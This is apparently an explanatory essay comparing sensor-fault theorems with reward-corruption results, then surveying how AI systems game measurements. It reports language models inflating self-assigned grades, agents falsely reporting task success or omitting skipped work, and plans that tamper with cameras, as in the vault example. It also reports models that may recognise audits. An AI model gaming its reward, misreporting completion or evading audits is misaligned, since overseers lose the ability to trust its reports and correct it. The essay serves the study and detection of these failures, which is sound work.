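An owner who wants to know when to stop therefore needs a measurement that training does not use, such as an overhead camera whose readings never enter the reward. Keeping the camera separate reduces the optimization pressure on its readings but does not eliminate that pressure. If the owner trains the robot fifty times and keeps the version that looks best on the camera, this is best-of-n selection with $n = 50$, and the camera's readings become the proxy being optimized.

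## First disagreement: how many measurements are needed to recover the truth

Roboticists expect a system to detect a false reading once it has enough other measurements for comparison. Researchers who study proxy objectives reply that measuring more proxies is still not the same as measuring the goal itself. Two sets of theorems, one about faulty sensors and one about faulty rewards, state precisely the conditions under which each group is right.

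### Why it takes more than twice as many sensors as faults

Suppose one sensor indicates that the robot has driven 10 m and another indicates 4 m. At least one is wrong, but the two readings don't show which. If at most one sensor is wrong, a third sensor's reading of 4 m shows that the robot drove 4 m, because a true distance of 10 m would require two errors. If two sensors could be wrong, the robot might still have driven 10 m.

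The same reasoning works for any number of sensors that measure the same thing. If at most $M$ of them are wrong, then $M+1$ matching readings must be right, because at least one comes from a working sensor. To be sure of the answer when readings conflict, the robot needs at least $2M+1$ sensors, so that the working ones always outnumber the others.

Most robots have sensors that measure different things, and their readings change as the robot moves. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend the rule to these cases with the model

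$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t).$$

$x$ lists the quantities that describe the system, such as position and speed, and $A$ describes how they change from one step to the next. $C$ describes how each sensor's reading in $y$ depends on those quantities. The error $e$ is zero for a working sensor and can be any number for a bad one. The only restrictions are that the number of bad sensors is limited and that the same ones stay bad throughout. The errors need not be random or independent. *On the computational complexity of the secure state-reconstruction problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) even allows an adversary who knows everything about the system to coordinate the errors.

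A state is *observable* from a group of sensors if the group's correct readings over time could come from only that state. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha prove in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks* that a system with $N$ sensors, up to $M$ of them bad, can always recover its state if and only if $N > 2M$ and the state stays observable after any $2M$ sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls this second condition *$2M$-sparse observability*.

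To prove this, suppose that two different states, $a$ and $b$, would produce the same correct readings from some group of $N-2M$ sensors. Suppose also that half of the remaining $2M$ sensors report what they would in state $a$, and the other half report what they would in state $b$. If the true state is $a$, the second half is wrong, and if it is $b$, the first half is wrong. Either way, only $M$ sensors are bad, so no calculation can determine which state is true.

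Conversely, suppose $a$ and $b$ both explain the readings with at most $M$ bad sensors each. At most $2M$ sensors are bad under one explanation or the other, so at least $N-2M$ are working under both. Those sensors would give the same readings for $a$ and $b$. If the state is observable from them, $a$ and $b$ must be the same.

### When counting sensors is not enough

A system can have many sensors and still tolerate very few faults. Suppose a stationary robot has three sensors for its east–west position and three for its north–south position. It can tolerate only one bad sensor, even though $N > 2M$ allows two out of six. If two of the east–west sensors give the same wrong answer, they outnumber the third, and the north–south sensors can't reveal the error.

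One of Fawzi and colleagues' own tests, a simulated electric power network with 35 sensors, has a more extreme weakness. By counting alone, the network could tolerate 17 bad sensors. But 34 measured power, and only one measured the angle of a generator's rotor. Without that one, the state was not observable, so the theorem strictly guarantees recovery in this network only if no sensor is bad. The researchers therefore excluded the rotor sensor from the simulated attacks.

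Movement can make up for sensors that each see only part of the state. Fawzi and colleagues give an abstract example that works like a circular conveyor belt. Suppose five cameras each watch a different one of five positions on the belt, and every box moves one position per step. After five steps each camera has seen every box, so the system can tolerate two bad cameras. If the belt stops, only one camera sees each box, and the system can't tolerate even one bad camera.

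Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems of this mathematical form tolerate the largest possible number of bad sensors for their total number of sensors. But the exceptions have a special structure that engineers often create when they build each sensor to measure one thing.

Even when the readings determine the state, finding it can take a lot of computing. The direct method looks for the smallest set of bad sensors that could explain the readings. With 35 sensors and up to 17 bad, there are about 17 billion sets to consider. Mao and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of bad sensors. In a test with 20 sensors, it recovered every starting state when up to five sensors were bad. The theoretical limit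 for almost all such systems is nine bad sensors.

Noise also weakens the guarantee. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) notes that the condition gives exact recovery only when neither the sensors nor the system's motion is noisy. If working sensors vary by 10 cm, a faulty one can be off by a few centimetres without being noticed. Chong and colleagues prove that one of their methods keeps the error bounded as long as the noise is bounded.

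The theorem does not help when the proxy is incomplete, because no sensor responds to what the proxy leaves out. The proxy-objective researchers are right about this case, since a hundred more distance sensors would not detect that the robot had knocked over a child.

### The same count for rewards

A learning system faces a similar problem when some of its rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues measure its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. They first show that no system can be sure of keeping regret low without some assumption about which rewards are false.

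The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a state with a true reward of $r$ in one world has a true reward of $1-r$ in the other. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves identically in both, and over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. This means every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot might observe the maximum reward for standing in the shower and a lower reward for baking cakes. The shower reward may seem faulty, but the cake reward could be the false one.

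Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that at most $q$ states give false rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even so, they construct sets of worlds in which two natural kinds of agent do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might give false rewards, the average regret is 0.99 per step, where the maximum reward per step is 1.

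One of these agents maximises the reward it observes, so a false reward attracts it. The other uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones and, after exploring, settles on the state that seems best. But its observations would be the same if that state were the worst, some other state were the best, and only those two observed rewards were false. Further visits provide no new evidence, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

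The agent can escape this trap if it can learn about a state's reward from another state. For example, the robot could leave the shower and ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observations are false, so the majority are right.

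This is the sensor rule with states in place of sensors and $q$ in place of $M$. It needs no separate observability condition because each observation gives the whole answer, as when every sensor measures the same distance. The option of a single safe state resembles the power network case, where the researchers had to assume the rotor sensor was safe.

A small example shows how much the extra observations help. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one gives false observations. In each state, the agent observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Any other rewards would make both states' observations false, so these must be correct. An ordinary learner observes only the current state's reward, so it sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only the possibility that the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 0,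 since that would make both observations false. Three possibilities remain.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one observation point per state, so it can meet the condition only if no reward is false. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations, made when the agent is back in the laboratory, could meet the condition. Without such evidence, they turn to quantilisation, which limits the damage without identifying the false rewards.

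The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but not that it is quick. The proof has the agent wander at random. For a world with 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 steps on average between any two states, the proof's upper limit is about 21 billion steps, though a sensible agent would need far fewer.

More seriously, the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This holds for a short circuit in the shower but not for a person who wrongly believes that the simulated hand is holding the object, because that person will give the same answer wherever the robot asks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations need a different analysis. They also point out that an agent cannot tell a world where every observation is true from one where all observations are false in a consistent way.

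### Six encoders against one camera

Both theorems allow faults to have a common cause, provided that the total stays within $M$ or $q$. Neither theorem provides this limit, so it has to be determined separately, and it is easy to set too low.

Suppose a robot has one camera and six wheels, each with an *encoder* that counts its turns. On ice, the wheels spin in place, so all six encoders indicate 10 m, while the camera correctly indicates that the robot has not moved. A majority vote gives 10 m, and adding more wheels would only increase the majority.

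A designer who treated the encoders as independent would also be very confident in the wrong answer. Suppose each encoder is wrong on 10% of drives and the camera on 5%. If the errors were independent, the chance that all six encoders are wrong and the camera is right would be $0.1^6 \times 0.95$, or about one in a million. The chance that all six are right and the camera is wrong would be $0.9^6 \times 0.05$, or 2.7%. The designer would therefore put the odds against the camera at about 28,000 to 1.

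Now suppose the encoders are wrong only when the robot slips, and then all of them are wrong together. The two chances become $0.1 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ and $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$. The camera is now right in about two out of three such conflicts, even though each sensor is as accurate as before.

A designer can get the right answer from the sensor theorem by setting the correct limit, $M$, on how many sensors can be wrong at once. One patch of ice can make six sensors wrong, so $M$ is at least 6 and the robot needs at least 13 sensors, seven of which must not depend on grip. The robot needs fewer sensors if the designer counts the six encoders as one source. It then has two sources, so it can detect a conflict but can't tell which source is wrong. A radio beacon that measured distance from the starting point would be a third source, and would let the robot resolve the conflict as long as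 only one source was wrong.

The same thing can happen in well-engineered equipment. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 stalled on a test flight and crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. Investigators found that improper maintenance had let water into the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, where it froze during the flight and disabled them. The pilots also made mistakes. Having several sensors gave little protection because water could freeze in more than one of them.

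### How many independent measurements a group is worth

Sources often share some of their errors but not all. If $n$ measurements have equally large errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent measurements would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of measurements,

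$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits this formula to Kish (1965). Six encoders with a correlation of 0.9 count as $6/5.5$, or about 1.1, independent ones. The effective number never exceeds $1/r$, however many encoders the designer adds.

| Correlation between errors | 3 measurements | 6 measurements | 100 measurements | Upper limit |
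|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Averaging a hundred measurements with a correlation of 0.4 reduces error less than averaging three independent ones. The formula describes only this reduction in error, not the chance that a majority is right, and it can be misleading if some pairs of sources are much more closely related than others.

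### Shared errors among language models

Six encoders on one patch of ice are an extreme case of shared error. Developers also use language models to judge answers and completed work, and often ask several models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions. In results from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In results from another 349 models, on questions with more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

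Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if their developers and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. When one model's answers served as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake.

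Kohli measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

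Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow human majority, since people disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the sentence pairs. But Kohli also found that the panel was worth about two judges on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two responses. The established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

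More recent models show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, chose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The correlation is uncertain because the models made few errors to compare. Its 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.68, which corresponds to between 1.3 and 1.6 independent judges.

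Ten judges built from five smaller models had a higher effective number, about 3.5, but they were right much less often, and independence helps little when judges are inaccurate. Combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models from different companies still did better, at 93.3%.

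Hossain and colleagues also found a case in which the effective number made the panel look more independent as its decisions became less reliable. They reversed the correct answers for some pairs on which judges with a particular bias already favoured the worse response, so that the majority was almost always wrong on those pairs. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the implied effective number from 3.4 to 6.0. They created this failure deliberately, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

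None of these results shows why the models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another type of judge. It suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and unwritten conventions, but its results don't distinguish between them. Until researchers know the cause, a designer can't be sure that a model from another company, or even another kind of model, will give an independent judgment.

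### Finding the limit for a particular system

Applying the theorems requires knowing the largest number of sources that can fail together, and applying the formula requires knowing the correlation between the sources' errors. A designer cannot work out either number from the readings alone. To find out which side's answer applies to a given system, its designer has to estimate these numbers from knowledge of what causes the failures and errors, and from tests with known outcomes.

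The designer can start by listing the possible causes of error and the sources each would affect. For the robot with six encoders, a camera and a beacon, ice affects all the encoders, darkness affects the camera, and a metal wall might affect the beacon. If that list is complete and only one cause occurs at a time, three sources are enough. A dark, icy corridor could mislead two of them at once, and then the robot would need five sources to be sure of the answer.

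The list will miss causes that nobody thought of, so the designer also needs to make the robot fail on purpose and compare every source with an outside record. Driving on ice a hundred times and checking the distance with a tape measure is more useful than a thousand ordinary drives, most of which involve no slipping. If the camera detects the slip in all 100 drives, it could still miss about 3% of slips. The result also applies only to ice like that in the test.

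For a panel of language-model judges, Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted answers, and their methods need about 100. That is probably too few for very accurate judges. A judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight errors in 100 examples, too few to estimate well how many it shares with other judges. The designer would need more examples, or harder ones that resemble the cases the panel will face.

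The most important result of such tests is how often every source gives the same wrong answer. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If all of a robot's sources wrongly indicate success on 2% of its drives, no way of weighing their readings can separate those drives from real successes.

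## Second disagreement: whether a check holds when the system gains by passing it

Sand gives way under Opportunity's wheels in the same way whatever slip limit the drivers set, and whether or not the cameras are running. But if engineers trained a driving policy to pass as many of the rover's slip checks as possible, the policy could learn to creep over the 20 cm that the cameras measured and rush the stretches between checks, slipping badly. Each check would be accurate, but the slip it measured would no longer represent the rest of the drive.

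The theorem about bad sensors holds even if an adversary coordinates the false readings, provided that it controls fewer than half of the sensors. Training can break that limit, because if a system's reward depends on every sensor, training favours any action that falsifies all of them together. Whether the roboticists' method still works therefore depends on which measurements the system can influence and which ones affect its reward in training.

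### When altering the measurement pays more than the task

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives conditions under which a system always gains by altering its measurement. In the paper's model, the system cannot directly see the state of the world, $s$. After each action it receives an observation $o$ and a reward $\tilde R(o)$ that depends only on $o$. The designer cares instead about $R^*(s)$, which depends on the state. A *task action* affects the observation only by changing the state, as driving a car changes what its camera shows. Other actions can affect the observation directly, as holding a picture in front of the camera does.

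Rewards run from 0 to 1. Africa and Ting assume that some manipulating action always brings an expected reward of 1, that the system can take this action in any state, and that no task action brings an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Let $\gamma$ be the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. A system that manipulates at every step collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest total possible. If it takes a task action first, it earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. The difference is at least

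$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}},$$

which is positive however patient or impatient the system is. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.9$, constant manipulation is worth 100 and constant honest work at most 90.

The proof is short because it assumes that manipulation is perfect, always available and without loss of reward. A robot, however, would usually have to reach the camera first. Suppose that takes $k$ steps with no reward, and that honest work earns $r$ per step. Manipulation is worth more only if $\gamma^k > r$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a system that earns 0.9 per step honestly would gain from a detour of up to 10 steps, and one that earns 0.5 would gain from a detour of up to 68. A barrier around the sensor therefore deters a competent system more than one that performs poorly, just as the delusion box was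 more attractive to an agent that expected little from honest work.

### Models that grade their own answers

A system that grades its own work meets the conditions about manipulation, because the grade is part of its action and the system can always choose the top grade. Africa and Ting point out that developers already rely on self-evaluation, for instance when they turn a model's critiques of its own answers into training data.

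To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three arrangements. In "control", the model answered and an external score was its reward. In "honest", it also graded its own answer, but the external score was still its reward. In "self-grade", its own grade was the reward. The last two used the same prompts, so if their grades differ, the reward is the likely cause.

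The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The external score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95. The external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the control arrangement. The self-assigned reward did not depend on the summary, so training did nothing to preserve the summary's quality. *Grade inflation*, the average self-grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. A model could inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it reached an accuracy of 0.75.

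In the honest arrangement, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. Linking the grade to the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the inflation on summaries, but most of it was present without the link. Some of that 0.55 may not be overconfidence, since a sound summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score.

Africa and Ting built the self-grade arrangement to satisfy their conditions, and the models behaved as predicted. The result is good evidence that models can quickly learn this kind of manipulation through ordinary training. It is weaker evidence about larger models or about manipulation that takes several steps. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate grades that do not set its reward, if it recognised that those grades influence whether people deploy it.

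### Reports of completion and the final state

When someone accepts an agent's claim to have finished without checking it, the agent is in effect grading itself. Advani's customer-service figures depended on how agents worded their closing messages, but a second part of the study avoided this. It used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as making payments and shopping, in which agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database and a program then tests the state of the apps. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent made such an entry, it wrote "success". Typically, the agent had read from the apps many times but changed nothing.

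That figure covers only failures, and only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. The other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, even if they had failed. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o. Among the newer models in the customer-service tests, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% (GPT-5.2) to 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview). In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

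Language models that control robots make the same mistake. *From Language to Action* (2026) had models direct a simulated robot and call a tool to declare each task finished, then compared their reports with the simulator's record. Every model that failed a task sometimes reported success anyway, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude never failed, so its results don't show how it would have reported a failure.

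These comparisons show that the reports are unreliable, but not that the agents gain from them. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that simulated robots often reported success when they had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end an attempt, and the test cannot distinguish the two. The study also found the opposite error. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the goal in 399 attempts but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it continued to issue navigation commands. A system that only sought credit would have reported those successes, so poor judgement probably explains some of the false reports too.

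The file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues is closer to ordinary work, because nothing obstructed the agents and every file fitted in their memory. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

How honest a model looked depended on whether omissions counted as dishonest. When Grok-4.6 had skipped files, it made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its reports, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok failed to mention the skipped files in another 65.9% of its reports, while Opus never made this kind of omission. Training agents only to avoid false statements would not penalize such omissions.

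Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber-security evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how its scorer worked. To measure how much of the problem comes from training, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it was rewarded for accepted reports, because separate models differ in too many other ways.

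### The diamond in the vault

A false refund is easy to expose because a database records the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system whose actions are too complicated for people to follow. In its example, an AI runs a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and a large array of protective machinery. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict from the present camera footage what the camera will show after a proposed series of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and a search picks the actions whose footage they are expected to like best. The search may choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera, because the footage looks just as good.

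Christiano and colleagues recommend adding more cameras but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat any number of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

They suggest using what the predictor already contains. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, and this is its *latent knowledge*. The designers could add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". They would train it on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

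Two quite different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* looks up the answer in the predictor's description of the world. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. In simple situations people are right, so both reporters give the same answer. But after a plan that fools people, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

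More training of the same kind would not separate them. Any labelling mistakes, such as those about the hand that only appeared to grasp, would favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues present this as a counterexample. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they looked for one plausible way training could fail, using a deliberately simplified predictor. The argument shows that success on easy questions does not guarantee honest answers to hard ones, but it does not show how often real training would produce a human simulator.

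The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the problem by looking for differences inside the predictor between cases where it predicts that the diamond will stay and cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Normally, it predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If it predicts the same picture for some other reason, that is a warning, even if nobody can put the reason into words.

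### Four datasets of falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, published in 2023 by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, turned the vault problem into an experiment. Each case is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the detection methods never receive in training. A *trusted set* contains simple cases whose measurements always match the true outcome. An *untrusted set* contains harder cases, including *fake positives*, in which every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur.

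| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond in a list | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Programs built from simple actions |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns its target profit | Bank website, phone call to the bank, transaction records | Stories in simple language from a smaller set of prompts |
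| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that an edited version should then contain | No edits that imitate those features |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the diamond set, a "robber" routine removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. Another routine has already overwritten the code that reports shine and the printed description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond. The stories are less exact because GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "truth".

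For most of the methods, the researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, including the falsified ones, then added a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A probe trained only on the trusted set, the obvious choice, can succeed there by tracking either the outcome or the measurements, much like the two reporters.

The most successful method, *probing for evidence of tampering*, trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from cases where the measurements contradict one another, a likely sign of tampering. The researchers then use the probe to look for the same internal signs in cases where all the measurements agree. Another method trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes will look the strangest. A third removes the information about whether all the measurements were positive before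 training the probe on trusted cases.

The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the diamond set, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and the method based on strangeness scored 0.91. Probing for evidence of tampering also did best on the stories, but scored far below a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing because they tended to rank fakes above real successes. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple methods but again scored well below the probe trained on the true answers. No method beat the simple ones on function correctness.

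A probe with a score of 0.93 can still reject many real successes when it is set to catch most fakes. Suppose its outputs for real and fake successes follow normal distributions of equal width, and the designer sets the threshold to let through 5% of the fakes. The probe would then reject about a third of the real successes. The diamond training data had four real successes for each fake, so fakes would fall from 20% of the apparent successes to about 2% of the accepted ones. A designer who can tolerate losing a third of the real successes might find that worthwhile.

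### What later work has achieved

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the best 2023 method on the diamond and story sets. They obtained 0.985 and 0.961, and quote the original scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect small differences in how the measurement predictor was trained explain the gap, and caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

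Their own method, ACE, does not use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that must both be right about the trusted cases. Training also strengthens the classifiers' disagreement on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the diamond and the other tracks the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the diamond set. On the stories, it did worse than that method but far better than the simple methods.

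This matters because probing for evidence of tampering requires failed attempts to learn from, and a skilled system might never leave any. ACE instead requires the designer to set a lower limit on how often the two interpretations disagree in the untrusted cases, and it performs worse if the limit is wrong. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

The higher scores don't settle the disagreement over checks, because the falsifications in the original datasets were ready-made. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that no system was trying to evade the detectors. They also anticipate a problem with training a system on such a detector. A system that gains from consistent measurements will produce few contradictory ones, which are the examples the best probe learns from. They suggest producing failed attempts on purpose in a safe environment, but did not test this.

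### A separate judge

The simplest remedy is to take grading away from the system. Africa and Ting's honest arrangement did this, and it removed the inflation in arithmetic and film reviews. But Advani's results suggest that a separate judge can also be unreliable. Advani tested whether five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell false successes from real ones in records of customer-service runs. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any instructions, even with the full specification of the task, though newer judges may do better. The judges tended to rate runs with confident closing messages as successes, whatever had happened. In AppWorld, where there were no such messages, they seemed to treat long series of actions as a sign of completion, and the best AUROC was 0.54.

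Those judges were separate from the agents but got most of their evidence from them, whereas the simulated user in the telecom tasks could inspect the outcome.

A separate judge therefore helps only if it has evidence that the system did not write, and if training for its approval does not lead the system to find the judge's blind spots. Researchers could test the second condition by training a system on a judge's verdicts while keeping a hidden record of the truth. The judge would pass if the share of approved work that is false did not grow as approval rose. In Gao and colleagues' simplified version of this test, the proxy reward model eventually failed.

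### Measurements outside the system's reach

Another remedy is to measure the result after the system has finished, with an instrument that it cannot alter. This prevents the system from changing the recorded measurement, but the system can still arrange what the instrument will observe. The vault's camera films after the plan has run, but the search chose the plan because of the footage it would produce. Read-only tests had the same weakness in ImpossibleBench.

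The remedy assumes that the system can neither reach the instrument nor produce the expected reading in some other way. A measurement that nobody used in training is safer, as with the overhead camera kept out of the reward. For example, if all the footage shows a diamond, someone could weigh the object or try to scratch glass with it.

An experiment could test whether agents produce false successes by editing the record or by staging what it measures. Researchers would train one group of agents on a record they can alter and another on a sealed copy, then compare the successes recorded for each group with the true outcomes. If false successes disappeared in the second group, the problem would be access to the record. If they persisted, the agents would be satisfying the measurement without reaching the goal, and sealing the record would not be enough.

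Some goals are also hard to measure well. Roger and colleagues expect the approach to work for concrete, short-term results, such as whether a power plant generates electricity instead of buying it elsewhere and reselling it. They doubt it would work for research whose value people can recognise only once it is complete. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do.

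### Random audits

If measuring the truth is possible but expensive, people can do it for a random sample. The conditions of Africa and Ting's result then no longer hold, because manipulation doesn't always bring the maximum reward. Suppose that honest work earns $r$ on average, and that a false claim of success earns 1 if nobody audits it and $-F$ if somebody does. With an audit probability of $p$, honest work pays better when

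$$p > \frac{1-r}{1+F}.$$

If honest work earns 0.9 and an exposed claim earns nothing, auditors need to check more than 10% of cases. If honest work earns only 0.2, they need to check more than 80%. A penalty of 9 reduces these figures to 1% and 8%. Hard tasks therefore need either many audits or severe penalties, and when penalties are severe, an honest system loses a lot if the auditor makes a mistake.

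Random audits also measure how common false reports are. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen reports and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Random audits are a poor way to find individual false successes, though, because checking 10% of runs catches only 10% of them on average. Advani's small statistical detector, which flagged customer-service runs by their wording, caught 72% of the false successes when it sent 10% of runs to people. About half of the runs it sent were false alarms.

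Targeted checks have a weakness that random ones lack, because a system can learn what triggers them. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which flipped about 20–25% of verdicts from both the detector and the language-model judges. Random checks can support targeted ones by supplying the 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class that the detector needed for a new type of task.

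Audits assume that the auditor can establish the truth and that the system cannot tell which cases will be checked. The second assumption looks increasingly doubtful for language models, because Africa and Ting cite evidence that leading models often recognise when they are being evaluated. To test whether audits deter false reports, researchers could train the same system at several audit rates and see whether false reports drop near the rate that the formula predicts. They would also need a second, hidden set of audits. If false reports were rare in the visible audits but common in the hidden ones, the system would have learned to recognise audits rather than to report honestly.

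### Reading internal states

The remaining remedy is to examine the system's internal representations instead of its results. *MCAIR* (2026) proposes using these representations to monitor and correct agents' false completion reports. Its definition of a false report covers cases where an agent could not open a required file and guessed an answer, or used a substitute source without disclosing it. A check on the final state alone would miss the problem if such an agent produced the right state by luck.

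This remedy assumes that the system represents the truth somewhere, and that a detector can distinguish it from what an observer would believe. But a detector can score well without making this distinction. In EleutherAI's *mad research update*, researchers trained detectors on easy examples and tested whether they could spot abnormal behaviour on hard ones. They realised that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing whether the name "Alice" or "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so they built a harder version with many different names, and kept the Alice-like and Bob-like names separate.

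Researchers can stage deceptions to test whether a detector has learned to report what happened or what an observer would believe. They know what happened because they arranged it, while an observer who sees only the footage will be wrong. A detector that gives the observer's answer in these cases is a human simulator, however well it did on ordinary ones.

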